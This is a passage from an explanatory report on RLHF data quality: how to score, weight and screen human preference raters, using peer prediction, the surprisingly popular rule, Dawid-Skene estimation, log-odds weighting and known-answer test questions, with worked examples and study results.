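*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts the idea to the comparisons used in RLHF, without requiring the organiser to know those figures. Suppose a rater says that response A is better than response B. If the rater is honest, A is probably good and B is probably poor, so a third response, C, will probably beat B and lose to A. Other raters compare C with B and C with A. The first rater gets a bonus of 2 if C beats B and loses 2 if C beats A. If the rater had preferred B, the bonus and penalty would swap.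 A rater who always chooses the first response without reading either earns nothing on average, provided the order is random. On real data about preferences for sushi and musicians, the payments favoured honest answers over misreports, although the data did not fully meet the theory's assumptions.

The Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It scores the prediction for accuracy and rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The related "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same information to choose an answer rather than to pay people. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state. The people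 who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg.

Prelec and colleagues model the question with two possible worlds. In the world where Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people say yes, and in the world where it is, 90% do. People know these percentages but not which world they live in. Suppose Philadelphia is not the capital, and people start out thinking the two worlds are equally likely.

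1. Someone who leans towards yes treats that as evidence and puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). This person predicts that 78% of people will say yes, a mixture of 90% and 60%.
2. Someone who leans towards no puts the chance at only 20% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4)) and predicts that 66% will say yes.
3. Since 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, the average prediction is about 73% for yes and 27% for no.
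4. The actual vote is 60% for yes and 40% for no. "No" is more popular than people predicted, so the rule picks it, correctly, although it lost the vote.

The truth serum scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In this example, "no" scores about +0.4 and "yes" about −0.2, so over many questions we can also use the scores to select raters who know things most others do not.

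Prelec and colleagues show that votes and stated confidence can be identical on two questions with different correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can always be right. The extra prediction provides the missing information. In their tests on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits and the rule had little chance to overturn the vote.

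A majority vote can suppress what members of the group know, as it did with the art prices. Most artworks sell for less than $30,000, so people unfamiliar with a piece sensibly guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority of a panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

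### Shared error, collusion and informed dissent

A developer that uses any of these methods to hire or pay people has to consider what happens when many raters make the same mistake, when raters coordinate, and when a few raters know more than the rest.

The similarity method can fail when raters share errors, even if their average accuracy is above 50%, because the algebra assumes independent errors. Suppose six of ten raters paste every question into the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time, and the other four work independently and are right 80% of the time. The average accuracy is 68%. Each chatbot user agrees with the other five on every question and with the independent raters on 56% of questions, for an average similarity of about 80%. Each independent rater has an average similarity of 60%. The method would therefore keep the chatbot users and reject the more accurate raters.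 Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between similarity and accuracy can break down when some subgroups are more closely correlated than others, although they found no sign of this in their datasets.

The surprisingly popular rule can overcome a shared error, but only if some raters know the truth and their answer is more common than raters predicted. If every rater believes that an invented citation is real, the rule can't correct them. It can also go wrong when raters underestimate how common a misconception is. If 30% of raters believe a myth and raters predict on average that 10% will, the rule picks the myth. This cannot happen in the model behind the rule, which assumes that everyone knows how common each answer would be in each possible world, but raters who have just read two long answers about tax law probably don't know that.

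Raters can also coordinate without communicating. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest labels earn at least as much as any other strategy that all raters follow. One of those assumptions is that a rater's label depends only on the rater's own honest impression. Suppose the raters instead always choose the longer response. Length puts any three responses in a consistent order, so each rater would earn about 0.67 per comparison on average, while honest raters who judge quality correctly 80% of the time would earn about 0.24. Raters who noticed the difference would have a reason to stop reading the responses. This is a serious problem for preference data, because reward models already tend to favour longer responses.

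Raters who all reversed their labels would also earn as much as honest ones, and no payment rule can prevent this without some outside knowledge of how often each answer should occur. A rater can manipulate the surprisingly popular rule by predicting very little support for an answer they favour, so that its actual support looks surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to the Bayesian truth serum. There is some evidence that such payments work. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which items they recognised from a list of brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

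Similarity and proxy scoring do worst when a rater disagrees with the majority because they know more. Suppose an expert is always right, and the majority of the pool is wrong on one question in ten. The expert agrees with the majority 90% of the time. A rater who knows nothing about the subject but always correctly guesses the majority's answer agrees 100% of the time and is right only 90% of the time. A developer that keeps only the 5% of raters who agree most with the majority may hire the guesser and reject the expert, whereas one that rejects only the lowest scorers will keep both. If raters learn that agreement determines their pay, the expert also has a reason to give the popular answer.

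Agreement is therefore safer for removing the worst raters than for finding the best. Kurvers and colleagues found that low similarity identified poor performers just as well as high similarity identified good ones, and someone who agrees with others no more often than chance is probably careless or confused. The surprisingly popular rule treats dissenters more fairly, but it needs many raters per item and an extra prediction from each, which would be expensive for a dataset with a single label per pair. A developer could afford to use it on a small sample of disputed items and check whether the raters it was about to reject had been right.

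## Weighting raters by their estimated error rates

A developer that has measured its raters can keep all of them and give the better ones more influence. Dismissing people is wasteful when their errors are independent, because several mediocre raters can beat one good one. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

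Their majority vote is therefore right 84% of the time, which beats a single rater who is right 80% of the time. The developer would need nine of these raters to match one who is right 90% of the time.

### How much each vote should count

When a good rater disagrees with several mediocre ones, the developer needs a rule for who wins. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, start from a result that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. Suppose that two answers are equally likely beforehand, raters err independently, and the developer knows the probability p that each rater is right. Then no rule makes fewer errors than a vote in which each rater has the weight

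w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets 0. A rater who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, because the opposite of their answer is right 70% of the time.

The 90% rater outvotes two 70% raters, whose weights add up to 1.69, but loses to three, whose weights add up to 2.54. This is because each label multiplies the odds of an answer by p / (1 − p), which is 9 for the 90% rater. Two labels from 70% raters multiply the odds by 5.4, and three multiply them by 12.7. If the 90% rater says A and three 70% raters say B, the odds are 12.7 to 9 in favour of B, so B has a 59% chance of being correct.

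In that group of four, an equal vote, with ties settled by coin toss, is right 85% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. The weighted vote is right 91% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best rater.

Berend and Kontorovich also show that the error of a weighted group shrinks roughly exponentially with the sum of (p − ½) × ln(p / (1 − p)) over its members. A rater who is right 90% of the time adds 0.88 to this sum, a 70% rater adds 0.17 and a 60% rater adds 0.04. By this measure, one 90% rater is worth about five 70% raters or 22 raters at 60%. A developer can use these ratios as a rough guide to how much more to pay for accuracy.

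The developer has to estimate p, perhaps from questions with known answers, and a short test can produce absurd weights. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten. Their estimated accuracy is then 100% and their weight is infinite, so they outvote everyone else combined. Berend and Kontorovich analyse one remedy, using p − ½ as the weight. This is safe even after a single question, but it undervalues outstanding raters. Someone who is right 99% of the time could outvote only two raters who are right 70% of the time, rather than five. Another remedy is to start with a prior belief about each rater's accuracy. If the developer considers every accuracy equally likely at first, this is equivalent to adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's score, so ten out of ten gives a weight of ln(11/1), or 2.40.

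### Estimating error rates without the answers

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates from their labels alone. Their method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. This is more flexible than a single accuracy figure. If raters label responses as safe or unsafe, for example, the matrix separates how often a rater labels safe responses unsafe from how often the rater labels unsafe responses safe.

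| Responses | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 and 3 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| 4 and 5 | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 6 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| 7 to 10 | safe | safe | safe | safe |

1. Guess the answers. The majority vote makes responses 1 to 5 unsafe and 6 to 10 safe.
2. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix, treating those guesses as correct. Ana catches all five unsafe responses but also calls one of the five safe ones unsafe. Ben and Cal each catch three of the five unsafe responses and never call a safe one unsafe.
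3. Re-estimate the answers. For each possible answer, multiply how common it is by the probability that each rater would have given the label they gave. For response 6, "unsafe" scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 and "safe" scores 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.10. The chance that it is unsafe is 0.08/0.18, or 44%. The other nine answers stay the same.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Response 6 now counts as 44% of an unsafe response and 56% of a safe one. Ana's estimated false-alarm rate therefore falls from 20% to 12%, and the share of unsafe responses that Ben and Cal miss rises from 40% to 45%. The chance that response 6 is unsafe becomes 66%, then 79%, then 86%, and approaches 100%.

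The algorithm overturns the majority because Ben and Cal often label unsafe responses "safe", so a "safe" label from them is weak evidence. An "unsafe" label from either would have been conclusive, and a single accuracy figure cannot capture this difference.

The final certainty is misleading. The ten rows of labels are only 1.7 times as probable under the final estimates as under those from the first pass, so it is still quite possible that Ana raised a false alarm. With hundreds of labels per rater, the estimates would be more reliable.

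Some evidence suggests that confusion matrices are worth estimating. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared three ways of combining labels over 60 runs, with some adversarial raters in the pool. Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting, while a vote weighted by one reliability score per rater barely improved on majority voting. Dawid-Skene's advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial raters. It grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters, like Ben and Cal, missed positives more often than they raised false alarms.

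Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the algorithm to preference labels that say A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. They drop pairs that the algorithm classifies as ties and train on the rest, giving less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. An evenly split pair gets a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one gets up to 1, whereas standard training would treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote.

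Their method assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the common belief that combining labels from raters who disagree recovers such a preference, since some labels may record weak preferences or none. On matters of taste, the method would also treat raters with unusual but sincere preferences as unreliable.

### When the estimates fail

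Dawid-Skene needs several raters to label the same items. With two possible answers, the algorithm has to estimate two error rates per rater plus how common each answer is, which makes seven unknowns for three raters. Three raters can produce eight patterns of labels, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the unknowns. Two raters give only three independent numbers for five unknowns, which is too few. Error rates can't be estimated from a preference dataset with one label per pair, so a developer would have to pay for overlapping labels on at least a sample.

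Even with enough overlap, the labels are not enough to determine whether the estimated answers are correct or reversed. If every answer in the example were reversed, along with every rater's confusion matrix, the solution would fit the labels equally well. The algorithm avoids the reversed solution only because it starts from the majority vote. If most of the pool is wrong, it will start near the reversed solution and probably stay there, because repeating the steps is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, as Huang and colleagues note.

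Shared errors are the most serious problem, because the algorithm treats every agreement as independent evidence. In the earlier pool, six raters copy a chatbot (60% accurate) and four work alone (80% accurate). The six always win the majority vote, so the algorithm estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the others at 56%. It therefore returns the chatbot's answers, which are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the four independent raters, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right 90% of the time.

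Known-answer questions help with all three problems. A single one would usually rule out the reversed solution, and learning that response 6 was really safe would settle the dispute about Ana. If the developer used enough of them to learn the ten raters' true accuracies, each chatbot user would get a weight of 0.41 and each independent rater 1.39. The independent raters would then decide every question unless they split two against two, and the weighted vote would be right 91% of the time.

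*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the two kinds of information. It had only two raters, both AI classifiers, so their labels alone could not have identified their error rates. The study therefore used 400 items with trusted human labels to set the algorithm's starting estimates.

### What weighting gained in a crowd of 315 people

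Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024), in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, tested weighting on a difficult task with real people. Participants sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven types, three of them cancerous or precancerous, on an app run by Centaur Labs, where Duhaime works. Most of the 315 participants were medical students, and about 65% had no dermatology experience. Three-quarters of the images were training images, for which participants saw the correct answer after responding. The rest were test images, for which they received no feedback. Each of the 1,511 test images received 21 to 25 labels. Hasan and colleagues used each person's accuracy on the training images to weight their labels on the test images.

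| Method | Accuracy on the test images |
|---|---|
| One label, chosen at random | 56.9% |
| One dermatologist | 74.7% |
| Eight labels, equal votes | 74.9% |
| The most accurate person who labelled each image | 78.0% |
| All labels, equal votes | 78.2% |
| All labels, weighted by each person's confusion matrix | 79.0% |
| All labels, weighted by training accuracy | 79.6% |
| The seven most accurate people, equal votes | 80.3% |
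| The four most accurate people, weighted by their confusion matrices | 80.5% |

Collecting more labels raised accuracy far more than weighting them did. Going from one label to all of them raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and weighting by training accuracy added another 1.4 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.3). The best combination of selection and weighting gained 2.3 points. The paper's discussion gives this gain as 3–4 points, but its detailed results do not support that. Even 2.3 is probably slightly too high, because Hasan and colleagues tried many combinations and picked the best one using the same test images they used to measure the gain.

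Weighting could add little accuracy, for two reasons. With more than 20 labels per image, most random errors had already cancelled out. Accurate people also contributed more labels, so they already had more influence on the result. The average participant was right on 43% of test images, but the average label was right 58% of the time.

The logarithmic weights did no better than weighting each person by their training accuracy, and the two methods disagreed on only 0.5% of images. Confusion matrices did slightly worse than either, unlike in the retail study. A matrix for seven types of lesion contains 42 separate error rates, and many participants had made too few training decisions to estimate them. For participants with fewer than 100, the researchers used the group's matrix instead.

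Adjusting for how common each type of lesion is raised the accuracy of log-weighted voting from 79.6% to 79.8%. But it lowered the average success rate across the seven types from 79.9% to 79.5%, because it favoured the common ones. Relying on the single most accurate person gave an average of only 69.0% across the types, compared with 78.2% for equal votes. A developer that cares about rare but serious errors should check for them separately, since they may barely affect overall accuracy.

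### Weighting people by what they add

Accuracy is an imperfect guide to a rater's value, because someone who is usually right about the same things as everyone else adds little to the group. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) proposed measuring each person's contribution instead. They score the crowd's average forecast with and without that person, then average the difference over past questions. People with negative contributions get no weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to their contributions.

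Suppose three forecasters give an event a 30% chance, a fourth gives it 70%, and it happens. Their average forecast is 40%, which scores 64 out of 100 on Budescu and Chen's scale. Without the fourth forecaster, the average would be 30% and the score 51, so the fourth forecaster's contribution is +13. Removing any one of the others would raise the score to about 68, so each of them contributes −4. The method rewards the informed dissenters whom selection by agreement tends to reject, but only after the organiser learns the outcomes.

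Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of them. They calculated the weights for each event using only the other events. The plain average scored 83.7, and the average of people with positive contributions scored 86.5. The contribution-weighted average scored 88.3, closing 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. On 90 later events, with weights based only on events already resolved, the contribution-weighted average beat the plain average 71 times.

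Weighting the same people by their past scores averaged 77.4, which was worse than not weighting them at all. One likely reason is that volunteers chose which events to forecast, so a high score could mean that someone had picked easy ones. Comparing each person with the crowd on the same events partly corrects for this. In Hasan's study, the app chose the images at random, which may be why past accuracy was useful there.

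The gains were smaller among professional economists. In the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, contribution weighting raised the score for inflation forecasts from 57.9 to 61.0, and an equal average of the top six contributors scored 62.6. Giving equal probability to every outcome would score 57.2. For economic growth, neither the plain nor the weighted average beat equal probabilities; weighting helps only if someone in the group has relevant knowledge. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later reported favourable results for contribution weighting in a multiyear geopolitical tournament.

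### Estimating whether ordinary users are paying attention

Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own questions, but they have no reason to choose carefully. The company cannot easily slip in questions with known answers or ask several people to judge the same pair, which rules out most of the usual checks.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should prefer the stronger model more often, while users who click at random should choose each model half the time. If careful users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, chooses it with probability

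½ + η(μ − ½)

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive user 62% and a careless user 50%. The company estimates how attentiveness varies across users, works out how attentive each user is likely to be, and discards labels from the least attentive.

The clicks alone cannot separate μ from η. A fully attentive user choosing between similar models (μ = 0.6, η = 1) and a mostly careless user choosing between very different ones (μ = 1, η = 0.2) both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore propose estimating μ separately, by having experts label a few dozen pairs.

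Cai and Li tested the idea with 400 simulated users who supplied 50 labels each. A reward model determined a user's choices when the user was paying attention, and the choices were random otherwise. They then trained a language model on the labels and measured how often its answers beat those of the original model. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the win rate from 63% to 67% and from 58% to 64% on one set of prompts, and from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68% on another. Filtering did not help when the same model wrote both answers.

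The experiment involved no real users, so it shows that the method can find careless users if they behave as the formula assumes. The main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so ranking users by attentiveness is much the same as ranking them by how often they choose the stronger model. Someone who asks simple questions that both models answer well, or who prefers the weaker model's shorter replies, would look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which would help more with users who ask simple questions than with those who prefer shorter replies.

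### Choosing whom to ask next

If a developer already has estimates of its raters' reliability, it can use them before collecting a label, to decide who should judge each pair. Researchers who study this problem call raters teachers and usually describe them with an extended version of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the true values of the two responses, and β measures how reliably the teacher's choices follow them. When β is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If A is better by 1, a teacher with β = 0 picks it 50% of the time and one with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time. The log-odds weight of a label equals β times the gap in value, so a teacher is more accurate when the gap is large than when it is small.

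A teacher may also be reliable on some subjects and not on others. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the question and simulated four teachers with different specialities. They used the teachers' comparisons to train AI systems on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Always asking the teacher with the highest β for the question, instead of a random teacher, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 on the walking task and from 396 to 756 on the balancing task. The balancing result is uncertain because each method had five runs and their results varied widely.

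Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's speciality, just as a chemist and a lawyer might both be unable to answer a question about the chemistry in a patent dispute. Choosing pairs that lay within one speciality helped slightly with walking but hurt balancing, unless the algorithm also favoured pairs on which its reward models disagreed. In all these experiments, the researchers told the algorithm which teacher was best at what. A real developer would have to estimate each rater's reliability in every subject, which takes many more labels than estimating one overall figure per rater.

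*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a less reliable teacher can be more informative, because a teacher's mistakes reveal how close two options are. Suppose a developer already knows that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A perfect teacher would pick A every time in either case, which would add no information. A teacher with β = 1 would pick A 62% of the time if the gap were 0.5 and 88% of the time if it were 2, so a few dozen labels on similar pairs would probably settle the question. The size of the gap matters in RLHF because it determines how strongly the final stage of training favours one response over another.

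For each pair, Barnett and colleagues' algorithm selects the teacher whose answer should bring its estimate of the values closest to the truth. They tested it with 21 simulated teachers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, comparing restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. In runs of 100 questions, repeated with 100 different sets of true values, its estimates were more accurate than those from always using the most reliable teacher or choosing one at random. It tended to select reliable teachers at first, to learn which features were good or bad, and less reliable ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

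This finding depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows. If a teacher instead clicks at random one time in five, regardless of the options, their mistakes carry no information about the gap. The algorithm was also given each teacher's β, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits systematic biases. A developer that wants to know the size of a preference can more simply ask careful raters how strongly they prefer a response and record their answers.

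*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost of querying teachers to the problem and drops the requirement to know β in advance. If two teachers repeatedly compare the same pair, dividing one's log-odds of picking the better option by the other's gives their relative reliability. A teacher who picks the better option 90% of the time has a β about 2.6 times that of one who picks it 70% of the time (2.20/0.85). At each step, the algorithm chooses whether to act on its current estimates or pay for another comparison, and which teacher to pay.

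In a simulated task of recommending conferences to a student, the algorithm earned more than methods that asked for a fixed batch of feedback at the start, and more than a version that could not choose its teacher. In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a laboratory test costing $62. The algorithm identified the best vaccine while paying for few tests. A policy of never testing scored slightly higher during the trial because it avoided the cost of tests, but it never identified the best vaccine.

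These problems had only three kinds of item, and the algorithm assigns probabilities to a small grid of possibilities, so it cannot yet train a large language model. It also assumes that all teachers share values and differ only in how reliably they express them. Freedman and colleagues warn that if estimates of β are biased against people of a certain education or cultural background, the system may stop asking them and so collect few of the labels that could correct the bias.

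## Screening raters with questions whose answers are known

Questions with known answers, which labelling companies call gold questions, can expose mistakes that most raters share. But somebody has to establish the answers first, and raters may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### From answer key to removal

The developer starts with items whose answers it trusts, and many projects use their clearest cases. For *SemStyle* (2018), a study of automatic image captions, researchers labelled a few clear examples by hand and later added items on which all three raters had agreed. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from items with very high agreement in an earlier round. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a reward model to select the comparisons it predicts with the most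 confidence and having experts check the shortlist.

If the answer key consists of answers that earlier raters agreed on, new raters pass by agreeing with them, even where those raters were wrong. A key that comes from a calculation or a careful expert avoids this problem but takes longer to make.

*QuALITY* (2021) describes an entry test for applicants to work on a reading-comprehension dataset. The test had a passage of about 3,000 words and ten multiple-choice questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, applicants could get at most one of the unambiguous questions wrong and had to spot at least one of the ambiguous ones. They earned $5 for taking the test and another $5 for passing. OpenAI also used a screening test to choose raters for InstructGPT.

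Once raters start work, the developer mixes more known-answer questions into their tasks and warns or removes anyone whose running score on them falls below the pass mark, which was 70% for *SemStyle*. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of these questions should be the square root of the number of labels a rater supplies, or 30 for 900 labels. Some developers show raters the correct answer after each question, which trains them but reveals which items were tests.

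An entry test can reject capable people who misunderstand the task at first. *POQue* (2022), which built a dataset about everyday events, therefore didn't use one. It gave raters feedback instead and kept those who improved over time.

### Carelessness and lack of skill

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as "Please select the first option". It catches people who click without reading. A rater can pass it and still be unable to tell a sound proof from a flawed one, so testing for that skill takes a question that resembles the real work.

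Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of question by asking 90 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, to pick the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were tests. Half the raters saw the tests as ordinary comparisons with a clear answer. The other half saw the same comparisons with an added line telling them which response to select. All the raters knew that a bonus depended on getting the tests right.

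Raters who got both realistic tests right were accurate on 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The realistic tests therefore separated raters better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. But that 4-point difference is about 0.3 of a question per rater, in two groups of only 45, so it could easily be due to chance. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about close calls.

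Many preference comparisons have no right answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of two competent replies to "What is the history of the bed?" If careful people split evenly, nobody can tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. Projects that collect preferences, such as Community Alignment, still have to decide which raters to remove, but they can use known-answer questions only to check whether raters read carefully and notice obvious defects.

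### How much a short test reveals

Suppose a rater answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least k right out of n is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed from x = k to n

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x answers are right. With ten questions, a rater who is right 80% of the time has a 20.1% chance of getting exactly seven right, 30.2% for eight, 26.8% for nine and 10.7% for ten. If the pass mark is seven, this rater passes 88% of the time. One who is right 60% of the time passes 38% of the time.

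The last two rows of this table assume that half the applicants are right 80% of the time and half are right 60% of the time.

| | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 21 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% rater passes | 88% | 68% | 38% | 94% |
| 60% rater passes | 38% | 17% | 5% | 18% |
| Guesser passes (two options) | 17% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 80% raters among those who pass | 70% | 80% | 89% | 84% |
| Questions asked per 80% rater admitted | 23 | 30 | 53 | 64 |

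Going from ten questions to thirty, with the same percentage needed to pass, admits slightly more of the good raters and fewer than half as many of the weak ones. But at *QuALITY*'s rates, it would raise the cost of finding one 80% rater from about $19 to about $50, and the developer would have to write and keep secret three times as many questions.

If applicants are plentiful, a ten-question test with a pass mark of nine works better than a 30-question test with a pass mark of 21. It selects a better group and uses fewer questions per good rater, although it turns away 62% of the good applicants. The longer test makes more sense for scarce specialists. A developer can also gather the extra evidence during paid work. If one task in ten is a hidden test, a rater's first 200 tasks supply another 20 answers.

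The same pattern holds when raters have more than two levels of skill, as they do in real pools. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) reports a simulation of 31 raters of varying reliability, in which every selection method did better with more known-answer questions. Accounting for the uncertainty in each rater's score also helped.

### Whether screening improves later work

In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) measured how accurately Mechanical Turk raters labelled images after a qualification test. In an easy task, raters said whether a balloon-like membrane was visible behind a cow. In a harder one, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of the image. The pass marks were eight out of ten on the test for the easy task and five out of seven on the test for the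 harder one. Three people labelled each image, and the researchers combined their labels with the Dawid-Skene method.

| Raters | Accuracy, easy task | Accuracy, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Unscreened | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Held the platform's "Masters" badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |

People who passed the hard test did best on both tasks, so the test probably measured diligence as well as skill at the hard task. The badge, a form of reputation, was useless for the hard task. But each screened group had only 16 to 26 people, so a few good raters could account for much of the gain. Screened raters also had to come back after the test, which may have selected the keener ones.

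Testing raters throughout the work seems to matter as much as testing them at the start. Hettiachchi and colleagues had people on Mechanical Turk draw boxes around faces in photographs, and scored how closely each box overlapped the correct one. Raters who got no known-answer questions scored 73.7 out of 100. Those who got them with feedback scored 75.5, whether the questions came only at the start or made up about one in five tasks throughout. But quality declined over time among raters tested only at the start, while it held steady among those tested throughout.

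Asking the questions often at first and then less often produced a score of 75.7, with 11 questions in the first 100 tasks instead of 20. The researchers then added bonuses, showed raters their current scores, asked extra questions after a failure, and blocked raters who failed three in a row and had a low average. The score rose to 79.3, but because they introduced these changes together, the effect of each is unknown. They had blocked nobody in the earlier versions, so those gains came from feedback, warnings and people choosing to leave.

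Hidden questions may lead to few removals when raters have already passed a demanding entry test. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took an entry test, and the 145 who passed marked the diseases named in medical abstracts. Only one of them was removed because of the hidden questions. Either the entry test had already screened out the poor raters or the hidden questions were too lenient.

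A developer can also write a separate test for each topic. *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (Mondal, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) studied whether videos about 20 research papers helped people understand the papers. Before evaluating the videos for a paper, people had to correctly answer at least seven of ten questions about the background knowledge it required. The questions left out the paper's own contributions, since the videos were supposed to teach those. This is more precise than asking for a computer science degree, because someone could qualify for one paper and not for another. A developer could screen raters of technical explanations in the same way, though a rater who passes, and so can follow a good explanation, may still not notice a misleading one.

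### Easy questions, leaks and faulty keys

The clearest questions have the most trustworthy answers, but they are often too easy to distinguish between raters. In the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability β for each rater, when the gap in value between two responses is 4, a rater with β = 1 picks the better one 98% of the time and a rater with β = 2 does so nearly 100% of the time. When the gap is 1, the figures are 73% and 88%. Both raters would pass a test made up of questions with wide gaps, though the second is much better at close calls.

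*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) recommends that an entry test cover the different kinds of question in the task and be hard enough that only people who fully understand the instructions can pass. The best test questions are difficult but have indisputable answers, such as finding a bug that the developer has planted in a program. But people who are good at finding planted bugs may not be good at questions whose answers nobody can yet check.

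Test questions can leak because raters talk to each other and can work out together which ones keep coming up. Suppose a rater who is right 60% of the time learns four of the ten answers in advance. That rater then needs only three of the other six to pass, and their chance of passing rises from 38% to 82%, almost the same as for an honest rater who is right 80% of the time. The usual defence is a large pool of questions that changes over time. The labelling platform used for *SemStyle* never showed anyone the same test question twice, so the number of test questions also limited how much work each person could do. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work that generated known-answer questions automatically, which makes them cheaper to replace.

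Raters may also save their effort for the tests. Making tests look like ordinary tasks helps, but a rater who knows the pass mark can still aim just above it, and longer tests make this easier. If the pass mark is 70%, a rater needs about 90% accuracy to be almost sure of passing a test of ten questions, but on a test of 300 questions, 75% accuracy gives a 98% chance of passing.

Liu and colleagues prove that this behaviour makes extra questions much less valuable. If raters' effort were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. When raters adjust their effort, the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), even with the best pass mark and pay. Going from 10 questions to 100 then cuts the variance by a factor of about 4.5. A developer that tests heavily should therefore set the pass mark near the accuracy it wants,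 not at a level that only excludes bad raters.

Mistakes in the answer key hurt good raters most. If the key is wrong on one of ten two-option questions, the chance of passing falls from 88% to 77% for the 80% rater and from 38% to 33% for the 60% rater. *SemStyle* revised or removed questions that raters consistently got wrong, and let raters challenge the key. Raters can do this only if they get feedback, because otherwise they don't know which questions were tests. But a question that most raters miss may reveal a shared misconception, so an expert should recheck it before the developer deletes it.

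### Raters who use AI

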